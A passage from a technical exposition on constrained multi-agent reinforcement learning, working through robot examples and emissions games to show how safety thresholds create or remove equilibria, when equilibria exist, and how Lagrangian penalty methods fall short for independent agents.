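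*Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) shows that, for a class of games with linear constraints, a constrained equilibrium is also an equilibrium of an unconstrained game in which each agent's cost includes a multiplier times the constraint. A slack constraint has a multiplier of zero, so it adds nothing to the costs of the original game.

The coin-toss argument holds only for agents that can randomise and whose sole objective is expected reward. If agents must choose a single action with certainty, they cannot take a small step towards a forbidden policy, and a constraint can still keep them at their current policy even if that policy is not at the constraint's limit. The argument also fails for agents with the variance penalty from the previous section, because a small chance of following a better policy can lower their objective.

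### Two robots and a limit of one half

In the first example game, two robots go fast with probabilities p and q, and each earns V = 3 − p − q + 3pq. The cost is the probability that both go fast, pq. Without a limit on the cost, the equilibria (p, q) are (0, 0), (1/3, 1/3) and (1, 1).

Requiring pq ≤ 1/2 keeps the first two equilibria, which have costs of 0 and 1/9, and removes the third, which has a cost of 1.

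New equilibria must lie on the curve pq = 1/2, where the constraint binds. Both probabilities are at least 1/2 on this curve, since neither can exceed 1. As p rises, Robot 1's reward changes at rate 3q − 1, which is positive on the curve because q is above 1/3. Raising p would therefore break the limit, and lowering p would reduce Robot 1's reward. The same is true for Robot 2 and q, so every point on the curve, with p from 1/2 to 1 and q = 1/(2p), is a new equilibrium.

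The reward on the curve is 4.5 − p − 1/(2p). It is 3.00 at the two ends, where one robot always goes fast and the other does so half the time, and peaks at 3.09 in the middle, where both go fast with probability √(1/2), about 0.71. Alatur and colleagues, who use the same threshold, identify the middle point as the best feasible joint policy. The reward would rise to 3.5 if one shared coin toss decided whether both robots go slow or both go fast. This is a correlated equilibrium of the original game, and it meets the limit exactly, so the constraint keeps it.

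Learners are likely to end up at one of the new equilibria. Suppose both robots start at a random feasible point, follow the reward gradient, and stop when they reach the limit. They reach (0, 0) if p + q starts below 2/3, which happens with probability 0.26. Otherwise they climb towards (1, 1) until they hit the curve, at a point that depends on where they started. An algorithm that improves one robot at a time also ends at a point that depends on the start. From (0.6, 0.6), robot 1 can raise p to 0.83 before reaching the limit. Neither robot can then improve, and the reward is 3.07, slightly below the best available.

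### Tightening the limit

For a threshold α, a point on the curve pq = α is an equilibrium if p and q are both at least 1/3. If one robot goes fast with probability below 1/3, the other earns more by slowing down, and the limit never prevents that. For example, at α = 0.2 the constraint binds at (1, 0.2), but robot 1 can raise its reward from 2.4 to 2.8 by always going slow.

The table shows how the equilibria change as the designer lowers the threshold.

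| Threshold α | Original equilibria kept | Range of p at the new equilibria | Reward at the new equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | (0, 0), (1/3, 1/3), (1, 1) | none | – |
| 0.8 | (0, 0), (1/3, 1/3) | 0.8 to 1 | 3.60 to 3.61 |
| 1/2 | (0, 0), (1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 to 1 | 3.00 to 3.09 |
| 1/3 | (0, 0), (1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 to 1 | 2.67 to 2.85 |
| 0.2 | (0, 0), (1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 to 0.6 | 2.67 to 2.71 |
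| 1/9 | (0, 0), (1/3, 1/3) | none | – |
| Below 1/9 | (0, 0) | none | – |

The game has three equilibria when the constraint has no effect, infinitely many at every threshold strictly between 1/9 and 1, two at exactly 1/9, and one below 1/9. Tightening the constraint therefore enlarges the set of equilibria before shrinking it. The curve of new equilibria covers the widest range of p at α = 1/3.

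Removing an equilibrium can leave behaviour almost unchanged. At α = 0.99, the constraint removes (1, 1), but the new equilibria all have p and q between 0.99 and 1. The robots still go fast together 99% of the time, which a designer would miss by checking only whether the unwanted equilibrium was gone.

Intermediate thresholds are worse, because when α is below 4/9, every new equilibrium gives the robots less than the 3 they would get if both went slow. At α = 0.4, the new equilibria are worth between 2.80 and 2.94, and both robots go fast 40% of the time. They would get more reward and take no risk at (0, 0), but a robot that slows down alone loses reward because its partner still often goes fast. With the same learning rule as before, 71% of random feasible starting points lead to these worse equilibria. Here a limit of 0.4 is a poor compromise between 0.8, where the new equilibria give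 high rewards, and 0.1, where only the safe equilibrium remains.

New equilibria also depend on the exact threshold. Each one on the curve is exactly at the threshold, so tightening the threshold makes it infeasible, and loosening it lets the robots improve. The point (0.8, 0.625) is an equilibrium at α = 1/2 but not at 0.49 or 0.51. The point (0, 0) is an equilibrium at every threshold.

In games with many states, a limit on a total across states doesn't determine how much each state contributes. The ten-room version of the example game originally has 59,049 equilibria in policies that depend only on the current room. If the expected number of rooms where both robots go fast is limited to 5, 46,716 of these equilibria are feasible and therefore kept. They include all 252 in which both robots go fast in exactly five rooms and both go slow in the other five. The limit also creates new equilibria,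 including one in which both robots always go fast in four rooms, each goes fast with probability 0.71 in two more, and both go slow in the rest, which again gives a total of 5. If going fast together is especially dangerous in the first room, the designer needs a separate limit for that room.

### Who has to respect the limit

The limit in the robot game is a shared constraint, so neither robot may raise pq above α. A designer could instead make only robot 2 responsible for keeping pq at or below 1/2 and leave robot 1 unconstrained. Robot 1 then always goes fast if q is above 1/3. The only equilibrium left on the curve is (1, 1/2), where robot 2 alone slows down.

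A playerwise constraint binds only one agent. *Constrained Games* (Altman and Solan, 2009) shows that to fully define a game with constraints, the designer must specify not only each player's rewards and constraints but also what value each player places on the others meeting theirs. The paper studies three such attitudes and finds that equilibria behave completely differently under each. A system can also combine playerwise and shared constraints, as in the model in *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026), where each player has its own constraint and all players share another.

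Braouezec and Kiani (2022), in *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, compare two games with the same rewards and limits. In the playerwise game, each agent has to meet only its own constraint. In the shared game, each agent's policy must leave everyone's constraints satisfied. They prove that every equilibrium of the playerwise game is also an equilibrium of the shared game.

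The proof follows the argument for kept equilibria. An equilibrium of the playerwise game meets every agent's constraint, so it is feasible in the shared game. At such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by a move that respects its own constraint, so none can gain by a move that respects everyone's. Requiring agents to respect everyone's constraints therefore never removes an equilibrium of the playerwise game, and Braouezec and Kiani observe that it typically adds some.

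Feinstein and Rudloff (2021), in *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization*, independently proved the same inclusion. They also showed that the equilibria the shared game adds are those where some player could do better, but only by making another player break a constraint. In one of their examples, two players each choose two numbers, with linear costs and constraints. The playerwise game has exactly four equilibria, while the shared game has infinitely many, made up of one of those four points and a chain of line segments connecting the other three.

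Sharing the constraints can also create equilibria where the playerwise game has none. In a game from Braouezec and Kiani, two agents each choose option 1 or 2 and want to keep their costs low. One can picture two robots choosing between corridors, where both save time by separating but robot B has to stay with robot A as its escort. With a cost of 0.5 for separating, the game is:

| | B takes corridor 1 | B takes corridor 2 |
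|---|---|---|
| A takes corridor 1 | Cost 1 each, B's constraint met | Cost 0.5 each, B's constraint broken |
| A takes corridor 2 | Cost 0.5 each, B's constraint broken | Cost 1 each, B's constraint met |

If only B has to respect the constraint, there is no equilibrium, because whenever the robots are together, A gains by leaving, and B then has to follow. If A must respect B's constraint too, A is not allowed to leave, and both outcomes with the robots together are equilibria. Neither is an equilibrium of the game without constraints, where the robots would separate.

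Braouezec and Kiani consider only agents that choose one option with certainty. Suppose instead that the robots can randomise and that the constraint caps the probability of separation at 0.3. If both always take corridor 1, the probability of separation is 0, so A can take the other corridor 30% of the time without violating the constraint. Both always taking corridor 1 is therefore no longer an equilibrium of the shared game. The equilibria are now the joint policies where the probability of separation is exactly 0.3, so the constraint binds at all of them. The playerwise game still has no equilibrium, since A can always choose a corridor that makes the probability of separation at least 1/2.

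### Who gives way

A shared constraint often leaves open which agent has to adjust. Braouezec and Kiani give an example in which two agents choose amounts x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and each wants its own amount to be small. Agent 1 has to keep the total at or below 1, and agent 2 has to keep it at or above 1/2. In the playerwise game, where each agent is bound only by its own constraint, the only equilibrium has agent 2 supplying the whole 1/2. In the shared game, where both constraints bind both agents, every split of 1/2 is an equilibrium, including the one where agent 1 supplies all of it. Neither agent can cut back alone, because the total would fall below 1/2.

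The split matters most when agents value the resource differently. Suppose two agents share a budget of 1, and agent 1 earns 3 per unit while agent 2 earns 1. Every split that uses the whole budget is an equilibrium, but the total reward ranges from 1, if agent 2 gets everything, to 3, if agent 1 does.

*Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same ambiguity with two delivery robots approaching a narrow corridor. Either can yield to avoid a collision, but a delay matters more for the robot carrying an urgent package. The paper proves that, in convex games under certain regularity conditions, changing how much responsibility each agent bears for a shared constraint moves the agents smoothly from one equilibrium to another. Every binding constraint stays exactly at its limit along the way, but the agents' total reward can change.

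Cao and colleagues then let a learning algorithm choose the division of responsibility that gives the highest total reward. They tested it on building energy, inventory, resource harvesting and driving tasks with 3 to 400 agents, using neural networks that fall outside the theorem's conditions. Average total reward was up to 29% higher than with methods that divide responsibility equally or give each agent a separately adjusted penalty. In the energy task, three buildings shared a limit on their combined electricity demand. The algorithm gave more responsibility to two buildings that had been cooling too much. They cooled less, became more comfortable and reduced the district's electricity use. So part of the gain came from correcting wasteful behaviour, not only from choosing among alternatives that were already efficient.

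### Emissions limits

Braouezec and Kiani apply their theorem to countries that burn fossil fuel. Country i chooses how much to burn, xᵢ, and its profit rises with xᵢ. Pollution crosses borders, so each country's limit applies to a weighted sum of its own and other countries' emissions.

In their two-country example, pollution flows from country 1 to country 2. The countries burn x₁ and x₂. Country 1 has to keep x₁ at or below S₁, and country 2 has to keep x₁ + x₂ at or below S₂. If S₁ = 3, S₂ = 2 and each country respects only its own limit, country 1 burns 3. Country 2 is then over its limit even if it burns nothing, so there is no equilibrium. If both countries respect both limits, every division of 2 units between them is an equilibrium.

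In the general model, each country in the playerwise game burns as much as its own limit allows. The playerwise game therefore has an equilibrium if and only if there are non-negative amounts at which every country exactly meets its limit. Braouezec and Kiani prove that the shared game always has an equilibrium.

The added equilibria may be bad for some countries. With S₁ = 1 and S₂ = 2, the playerwise game has one equilibrium, where each country burns 1. This is still an equilibrium in the shared game, but so is every outcome in which country 1 burns less than 1 and country 2 burns the rest of the 2 units. At one extreme, country 2 burns 2 and country 1 burns nothing, because any emissions from country 1 would put its neighbour over the limit. An agreement meant to protect country 2 from its neighbour's pollution can therefore let country 2 use the whole allowance.

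The theorem applies only if the shared constraint consists of the individual limits taken together. Braouezec and Kiani contrast this with a 2005 model by Tidball and Zaccour, which replaces each country's separate cap with one cap on the total. Suppose the separate caps are 3 and 2, country 1 wants to burn only 1 unit, and country 2 wants to burn as much as it can. Under the separate caps, they burn 1 and 2 units. Under a combined cap of 5, country 2 can burn 4, so the old equilibrium is lost. Pooling the caps gives some agents options that the separate caps ruled out, whereas mutual restraint only removes options.

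### When agents can still break the limit

An equilibrium created by a constraint is stable only if players actually cannot make the forbidden deviations. Boufous and colleagues acknowledge the objection that players may be able to choose infeasible strategies anyway. They list the usual replies (agreements, self-restriction and outside enforcement such as regulation) but do not pursue the problem further. Braouezec and Kiani distinguish external coercion, where an enforcer can fine an agent that breaks the rules, from internal coercion, where the agents agree to restrain themselves and nobody can fine them. They assume that the agents have already reached a binding agreement and do not model how they reached it.

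Whether such an assumption is reasonable for a learning system depends on who controls the agents after training. If one organisation trains all the agents and then freezes their policies, they can no longer deviate, and their expected costs stay the same as long as the environment does. If the agents keep learning without the constraint, or if different owners can replace them, the deviations allowed in the original game become possible again.

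The table shows what would happen in the robot game if the designer trained with a limit of 1/2 and then stopped enforcing it.

| Equilibrium in training | Reward | Most a robot can gain by ignoring the limit | Outcome if both keep following the reward gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3.00 | 0 | Both stay slow |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 2.67 | 0 | They stay, unless something disturbs them |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 3.09 | 0.33 | Both always go fast |
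| (1, 1/2) | 3.00 | 1 | Both always go fast |

Continued learning from any new equilibrium leads to the outcome the constraint was meant to prevent. This is true at any threshold between 1/9 and 1, because p + q is above 2/3 everywhere on the curve. The kept equilibria need no enforcement, since they are also equilibria of the original game. A system that stayed within its safety limit throughout training could therefore be at either kind of equilibrium, and its training costs alone may not be enough to tell which.

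A constraint can create an equilibrium that players would leave if the constraint were not enforced. Boufous and colleagues construct an example in Chicken, a game in which each of two players is either peaceful or aggressive. In their constrained correlated equilibrium, both players are aggressive, the worst outcome for both, a third of the time. Each player's expected payoff is 4.33. Always being peaceful would raise it to 4.67, but the constraint forbids that. The switch would also prevent the worst outcome.

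An outside enforcer has to make violations unprofitable. At (1, 1/2), robot 2 gains 1 by always going fast, so the expected fine must be at least 1. If the enforcer detects one violation in ten, the fine itself must be at least 10.

Violations are also harder to detect when the limit is on an average. Under a threshold of 1/2, seeing both robots go fast in a single run does not show a violation, since they are allowed to do so half the time. Seeing it in all of ten independent runs would be strong evidence, because robots that stay within the limit would produce that result with probability at most 1/1,024.

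With a physical barrier, there is no need to detect violations. *Games with forbidden situations. Models with hard constraints* (2010) studies conflicts in which breaking a constraint is physically impossible, and its companion, *Games with forbidden situations. Models with soft constraints* (2010), covers those in which it is possible but undesirable for at least one player. A mechanical interlock could stop the two robots from ever going fast at the same time, which amounts to a threshold of 0. It could not by itself impose a threshold of 1/2, because that threshold limits how often both go fast. With the interlock, the only equilibrium is for both to go slow, and neither robot would gain by changing its policy alone if the interlock later failed.

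## How tight a threshold can be before equilibria disappear

In the robot game, both robots going slow remains an equilibrium however low the threshold is, but many games have no such fallback. A threshold can be so tight that no joint policy meets it, or many joint policies can meet it without any of them being an equilibrium. Training may fail to settle in either case. The designer has to loosen a threshold that no joint policy meets, but if only the equilibrium is missing, changing which agents the constraint binds may restore it.

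### The lowest achievable cost

If the designer knows the transitions and costs, a linear program gives the lowest expected cost that any joint policy can reach. Its unknowns are the occupancy measures μ(s, a), here for joint actions instead of one agent's actions. The program is to minimise

Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ)

subject to μ(s, a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s′,

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σ μ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a),

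where ρ(s′) is the probability that play starts in s′. The equation makes the time spent in each state match the rate at which play starts there or arrives there. To turn the solution into a policy, divide μ(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of joint action a in that state.

If the minimum is above the threshold, no joint policy is feasible. Suppose two slow robots still drop the beam on 2% of trips, and every other combination of speeds is worse. The robots then cannot meet a threshold of 1%, however long they train.

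The program treats the agents as a single controller that picks joint actions. With one constraint, this doesn't change the answer, because minimising one cost is an ordinary Markov decision process. Such a process has a deterministic optimal policy, and each agent can follow its own part of that policy without a shared signal.

With several constraints, the designer adds all of them to the program and checks whether any μ satisfies them together. Whether they can be met may now depend on coordination. Suppose the robots must both go slow on at least half of all trips and both go fast on at least half. They can do this by sharing one coin toss per trip. Independent robots cannot, because each would have to go fast with probability at least 1/2, and then both would go slow with probability at most 1/4. Passing the test therefore guarantees only that agents with a shared signal can meet the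 constraints. Checking whether agents can meet them without one is much harder. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, by Philip Jordan and Maryam Kamgarpour, cites a 1986 result by Witsenhausen that finding a feasible joint strategy is NP-hard even for two players.

The same program can measure how far the thresholds can be tightened. The designer replaces each threshold αⱼ with αⱼ − t and finds the largest t for which a solution exists. If this value is negative, no joint policy is feasible under the original thresholds, and if it is zero, the constraints can be met but with no slack.

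### Feasible policies but no equilibrium

Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour (2025), in *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games*, give a small game with the second kind of failure. Two players each choose action 1 or 2. Both earn 1 if player 1 chooses 1 and player 2 chooses 2, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 needs the outcome (1, 1) to occur at least half the time, and player 2 needs (1, 2) at least a third of the time. Each is bound only by its own requirement. (A minimum like this is a cost threshold in another form: charge 1 whenever the outcome does not occur.)

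Feasible joint policies are easy to find. For example, player 1 can always choose 1 while player 2 chooses 2 40% of the time. But no feasible joint policy is an equilibrium. Let x be the probability of (1, 1) and y the probability of (1, 2), so that both players expect a reward of y. If player 2 switches to always choosing 2, every (1, 1) becomes a (1, 2), and the reward rises from y to x + y. The switch violates player 1's requirement, but player 2 only has to meet its own, which it still does.

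This argument does not assume that the players randomise independently, so there is no correlated equilibrium either. There is also no good approximate one, because player 2 gains x by switching, and x is at least 1/2 at every feasible joint policy. The game that lost its equilibrium to a small variance penalty still had a good approximate one.

Loosening player 1's requirement helps less than one might expect. The table shows the effect of changing player 1's minimum while player 2's stays at 1/3.

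| Player 1's minimum for (1, 1) | Each player bound by its own minimum | Both players bound by both minimums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equilibrium worth 1 | Equilibrium worth 1 |
| 0.01 | No equilibrium | Equilibrium worth 0.99 |
| 1/2 | No equilibrium | Equilibrium worth 1/2 |
| 2/3 | No equilibrium | Equilibrium worth 1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | No feasible policy | No feasible policy |

With separate requirements, any minimum above zero removes the equilibrium. At a minimum of 0.01, there is still an approximate equilibrium, in which player 2 can gain only 0.01 by deviating. With shared requirements, an equilibrium exists as long as both minimums can be met together.

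Equilibria can disappear even when players don't randomise and all rewards and constraints are linear. In an example by Jordan and Kamgarpour, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1 and want their own number to be low, but each has a constraint that the *other* player's number be at least 1/2. Neither player can affect its own constraint, so at any feasible pair each would cut its number to 0, violating the other's constraint, and there is no equilibrium. If both players had to satisfy both constraints, each choosing 1/2 would be an equilibrium.

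When no equilibrium exists but some outcome is still needed, *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* proposes penalising each player for breaking its own constraint, finding an equilibrium of the penalised game, and taking the limit as the penalty grows. The paper proves that this limit exists for a broad class of games in which each player chooses a single number, but the limit may still break the constraints. In the example just described, each player chooses 0 at every penalty weight because its own number has no effect on its penalty, so the limit breaks both constraints by the full 1/2.

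### What the existence theorems require

Several theorems give conditions that guarantee a constrained equilibrium. The table lists them roughly from the most demanding conditions to the least, but the order is not exact because the theorems cover different kinds of game. Two rows cover Markov games. The rest cover one-step games in which each player's reward is concave (or nearly so) in its own strategy, including matrix games with randomised actions.

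| Result | Games | What the thresholds must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Shwartz, 2000 | Markov games, playerwise constraints | Whatever the others do, each agent can meet its own constraints with room to spare |
| Debreu, 1952 | One-step games, playerwise constraints | Whatever the others do, each agent can meet its own constraints |
| Rosen, 1965 | One-step games, shared constraints | Some joint strategy is feasible, and the feasible region is convex |
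| Jordan and Kamgarpour | One-step games, shared constraints | Some joint strategy is feasible, and at any limit each agent alone can move away from every binding constraint at once |
| Ni and colleagues | Markov games, shared constraints, correlated equilibrium | At any limit, each agent can mix all of its deterministic deviations and stay feasible |

The condition in the first row is the strong Slater condition. Altman and Shwartz proved that it guarantees a Nash equilibrium in finite constrained Markov games. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2023) extends the result to general state spaces and undiscounted rewards, if the expected length of play is bounded whatever the agents do. The equilibrium policies depend only on the current state, but no agent can gain even by switching to a policy that depends on the whole history.

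With two agents and one constraint each, a designer can check the strong Slater condition by solving a zero-sum game for each agent. In the game for agent i, that agent tries to minimise its cost and the other tries to maximise it. The condition holds for agent i exactly when its threshold is above the value of this game.

That value can be far above the lowest achievable cost. Suppose two robots each pick one of two corridors, and robot 1 must limit the probability that they pick the same one. They can reduce it to 0 by cooperating. But if robot 2 tries to meet robot 1, robot 1 can do no better than toss a coin, and they meet half the time. The strong Slater condition therefore needs a threshold above 1/2. If robot 2 earns a reward for meeting robot 1, no feasible joint policy is an equilibrium at any threshold below 1/2, because robot 2 can choose robot 1's more likely corridor and raise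 the probability of a meeting to at least 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the condition fails, but both robots tossing coins is still an equilibrium if robot 1 has no preference between corridors.

Ni and colleagues describe the strong Slater condition as necessary for playerwise constraints, but their example shows only that equilibria can fail to exist without it. They also say the condition is often unrealistic, because in traffic it would require every vehicle to be able to avoid collisions whatever the other drivers do.

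Debreu's theorem does not require room to spare, but each agent must still have a feasible reply to everything the other agents might do. The set of feasible replies must also change continuously as the others change their strategies. Rosen's theorem has no such worst-case requirement, so it can apply even if one agent could overspend a shared budget and leave the others with no feasible reply. But it requires convexity, which fails for many constraints on randomised actions. In the robot game with a limit of 1/2 on pq, the points (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1) are feasible, but the point midway between them has a cost of 0.5625, which is over the limit.

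Jordan and Kamgarpour remove both restrictions for constraints that are well behaved in each player's own strategy. The feasible region may be curved or split into separate pieces. They prove that each piece can be shrunk continuously to a point, which is enough to apply a fixed-point theorem. They then have players respond one after another, because simultaneous responses could take the players outside a nonconvex region.

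Their condition can fail at a single threshold. Suppose two players choose numbers between 0 and 1 and must keep (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) at or above α. At α = 0, the feasible region is two squares that touch at (1/2, 1/2), where neither player alone can increase the product. The condition holds if the threshold is slightly lower, which joins the squares, or slightly higher, which separates them.

In the robot game, the condition holds at every positive threshold below 1, and so do the strong Slater condition and Debreu's condition. All three fail at 0, even though both robots going slow is an equilibrium there. The general theorems therefore often don't apply when designers need to rule out an event completely, and designers have to prove that an equilibrium exists another way.

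### Nash equilibria in Markov games

The weaker condition of Ni and colleagues can hold even when thresholds are as tight as possible. In one of their examples, two players must produce each of the four joint actions at least a quarter of the time. The only feasible joint policy makes all four equally likely, so it is automatically an equilibrium. The weaker condition holds here, although the strong Slater condition fails. Raising any of the four minimums, even slightly, would leave no feasible policy.

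They concentrate on correlated equilibria because a shared signal makes the set of feasible occupancy measures convex. In their proof, they move the occupancy measure towards an agent's best feasible deviation, by an amount proportional to the agent's gain, and look for a fixed point, where the measure does not move. However, the printed proof has a gap because it takes the union of the agents' separate maps. A point is fixed under the union when just one agent has nothing to gain, even if others could still gain, so the proof does not establish the theorem, though the theorem may still be true.

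It is an open problem whether a similarly weak condition guarantees a Nash equilibrium in Markov games with shared constraints, and both papers leave it for future work. Without a shared signal, the feasible occupancy measures no longer form a convex set. The result for one-step games does not carry over either, because an agent's value in a game with many states is generally not concave in its state-by-state policy.

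The gap matters only when agents' interests differ. If all agents receive the same reward and share all constraints, a best feasible joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, just as the best joint policy was for teams with a shared variance objective. This requires only that some joint policy is feasible, even if it satisfies the constraints with no slack. The same holds in potential games, with the potential function in place of the shared reward. Shared rewards alone are not enough, since the two players in the game without an equilibrium had identical rewards but separate constraints.

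A designer might also ask whether any equilibrium of the original game meets a set of thresholds. Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) note in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* that when the thresholds apply to the agents' expected payoffs, no algorithm can answer this in every case, even for ten-player games that are certain to end. They give an exponential-time algorithm for the version that asks for an approximate equilibrium.

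### Budgets that agents may never exceed

A limit on an expected cost applies only to the average, so single runs can go far over it. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter limit, the anytime constraint, under which each agent's accumulated cost must stay within its budget Bᵢ at every step of every possible run:

P(cᵢ,₁ + … + cᵢ,ₕ ≤ Bᵢ for every step h) = 1.

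An anytime-constrained equilibrium is a constrained equilibrium with this condition in place of the limit on expected cost.

An anytime budget may have to be higher than an expected budget to be feasible, because it is the stricter limit. Suppose two robots share jobs of 5, 4 and 3 hours. If they toss a coin for each job, each works 6 hours on average, so an expected budget of 6 hours each is feasible. But the most even split of the jobs is 5 hours and 7 hours, so an anytime budget has to be at least 7 hours.

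Deciding whether a long list of jobs can be split equally is a classic hard problem. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a problem of this kind to prove that finding a feasible policy is NP-hard even for a single agent with several budgets. McMahan and Zhu prove the same for two-player zero-sum games. The linear program for expected costs therefore cannot replace a feasibility test here, and no fast test works in every case unless P = NP.

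The exact algorithm tracks each agent's spending so far and allows only joint actions from which the agents can still finish within budget. It runs in polynomial time when the costs need only a few digits of precision. A second algorithm rounds the costs and runs in polynomial time when the largest cost is not too large relative to the budget, but its policies may slightly exceed the budget. A designer can allow for this by giving the algorithm a smaller budget, as long as that budget is still feasible.

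### Safety in every state

Some safety requirements do not allow even one violation. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) requires a safety measure h(x) to be at least 0 in every state x that the agents visit. Whether the agents can meet this requirement depends on where they start, because from some safe states a later violation is unavoidable.

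Suppose two cars are driving towards each other at 3 cells per step. At each step, a car can reduce its speed by 1 before it moves, so each needs 2 + 1 = 3 cells to stop, or 6 cells in total. If the gap is 5 cells, no joint policy can prevent a collision, but a rule that only forbids collisions would still allow this state because the cars have not collided yet.

The feasible region consists of the states from which the agents can stay safe forever. Li and Azizan identify it with a safety value function, which for a given joint policy satisfies

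V(x) = γₕ min{h(x), V(x′)},

where x′ is the next state and γₕ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. V(x) is at least 0 exactly when x and every later state are safe. The agents take turns improving this value. Inside the region they have found, they maximise their shared reward using only actions that keep them there. Outside it, they try to keep violations small.

Li and Azizan prove that the method converges to a constrained equilibrium in games with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and a shared reward. But the region it finds may be too small, because the agents stop when none of them can improve safety alone. For example, if catching a falling beam takes two robots and neither is trying, neither can help by changing only its own policy. The algorithm can then classify a recoverable state as unrecoverable.

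MADAC, a neural-network version of the method, earned much higher rewards than existing methods on safe multi-agent benchmarks, with fewer constraint violations. It only approximates the method covered by the proof, so it isn't guaranteed to be safe or to reach an equilibrium.

### Choosing a threshold

For an expected cost, the designer should estimate the lowest achievable value and set the threshold above it by more than the error in that estimate. Suppose the safest known policy drops the beam on 2% of 1,000 simulated trips. The standard error is about 0.44 percentage points, so a threshold of 2.5% might be barely feasible or infeasible. With 10,000 trips, the standard error falls to 0.14 points, and the same threshold is more than three standard errors above the estimate.

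A margin also makes learning easier. Jordan and Kamgarpour give an algorithm for potential games with shared constraints that stays feasible throughout training and reaches an ε-approximate equilibrium in a number of updates proportional to 1/ε³. It has to start from a joint strategy that satisfies the constraints with some margin, and it caps the size of each update in proportion to the margin that remains. If the threshold leaves almost no margin, the agents can change their strategies only very slightly at each update.

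A shared constraint is safer where the requirement allows it, because the designer needs to find a joint policy that works, rather than ensure that each agent can stay within its own limit whatever the others do. However, one agent may end up with most of the burden, as in the emissions example. Shared constraints also make little sense if the agents belong to different owners and nobody can make one respect another's limit. The designer can then try to define each agent's cost by what it controls, such as a vehicle's own speed and braking distance instead of its collisions, so that each threshold only has to be above what that agent can achieve by itself.

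## Replacing a constraint with a penalty

Most multi-agent learning algorithms maximise rewards and cannot enforce a limit on an expected cost. Designers therefore often turn the limit into a penalty and let the training program adjust the penalty's weight, called the multiplier, until the agents comply. Researchers call this the primal-dual or Lagrangian method. It finds the best reward that the limit allows when there is one agent, but with several independent agents it can fall short of that reward and produce policies that break the limit.

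### The method, and why it works for one agent

For a single constraint C(π) ≤ α, the program works as follows:

1. Start with a multiplier λ of 0.
2. Subtract λc(s, a) from every agent's reward and train the agents until they settle.
3. Estimate the expected cost C(π) from sample runs.
4. Add η(C(π) − α) to λ, where η is a small step size. If λ becomes negative, reset it to 0.
5. Return to step 2.

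The multiplier rises while the agents break the limit and falls while they are strictly within it. The method is attractive mainly because step 2 is an ordinary learning problem. Alatur and colleagues prove that adding the penalty to a potential game gives another potential game, so existing algorithms for such games still apply.

To see what the method computes, suppose there is one reward V to maximise. For a fixed λ, let d(λ) be the highest value of

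V(π) + λ(α − C(π))

over all policies, including those that break the limit. For a feasible policy, the second term is zero or positive, so d(λ) is at least as high as the best feasible reward. Every multiplier therefore gives an upper bound, and the lowest of these is the dual bound. The duality gap is the dual bound minus the best feasible reward.

With one agent, the duality gap is zero. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its expected cost on the horizontal axis and its expected reward on the vertical axis. Both are linear in the occupancy measure, and the average of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable, so the points fill a convex region. A multiplier λ selects the points where a line of slope λ touches the region's top edge from above. Because the region is convex, some such line touches the edge at every cost, including α.

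A zero gap does not guarantee a feasible policy. Suppose one controller drives both robots in the first example game. It earns 4 when both go fast and 3 when both go slow, and both may go fast on at most half of all trips. At λ = 1, either choice is worth 3 after the penalty, so the controller is indifferent, but only an equal mixture of the two earns the best feasible reward, 3.5. The controller always goes fast at λ = 0.99 and always goes slow at λ = 1.01.

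### Two independent robots

Now let the robots choose independently, going fast with probabilities p and q, with the limit pq ≤ 1/2. The penalised reward is

3 − p − q + (3 − λ)pq.

This is the collision penalty from earlier. Both robots going slow is an equilibrium at every λ, while both going fast and the mixed equilibrium at p = q = 1/(3 − λ) disappear above λ = 2. The last column of the table assumes that the robots follow the gradient of the penalised reward.

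| Multiplier λ | p and q at the mixed equilibrium | Cost there | Original reward there | Random starts that end with both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2.67 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 3.00 | 22% |
| 1.59 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 3.09 | 17% |
| 1.9 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 3.66 | 2% |
| Above 2 | none | – | – | 0% |

At λ = 1, the average cost over random starts is exactly 1/2, so the robots appear to meet the limit even though half the runs end with both robots always going fast.

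The best feasible joint policy is still (0.71, 0.71), with a reward of 3.09. (Alatur and colleagues print this reward as both 3.09 and 3, and 3.09 is correct.) At λ = 3 − √2, or about 1.59, this policy is the mixed equilibrium but also a saddle point of the penalised reward. Neither robot can gain by changing its policy alone, but both gain if they speed up together or slow down together. Gradient learners that start at (0.70, 0.70) end up always going slow, and those that start at (0.72, 0.72) always going fast.

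Adjusting the multiplier λ does not help, because the cost at the mixed equilibrium rises with λ. If that cost is slightly too high, step 4 raises λ, which makes the cost at the new mixed equilibrium even higher.

### The price of acting independently

For a fixed λ, the highest penalised reward is always at a corner of the square of policies. Including the constant λ/2, the penalised reward is 3 + λ/2 when both agents go slow and 4 − λ/2 when both go fast. The larger of the two is lowest at λ = 1, where both equal 3.5. This is the dual bound, so the duality gap is 3.5 − 3.09 = 0.41. Both policies attain the bound, but only the slow one is feasible.

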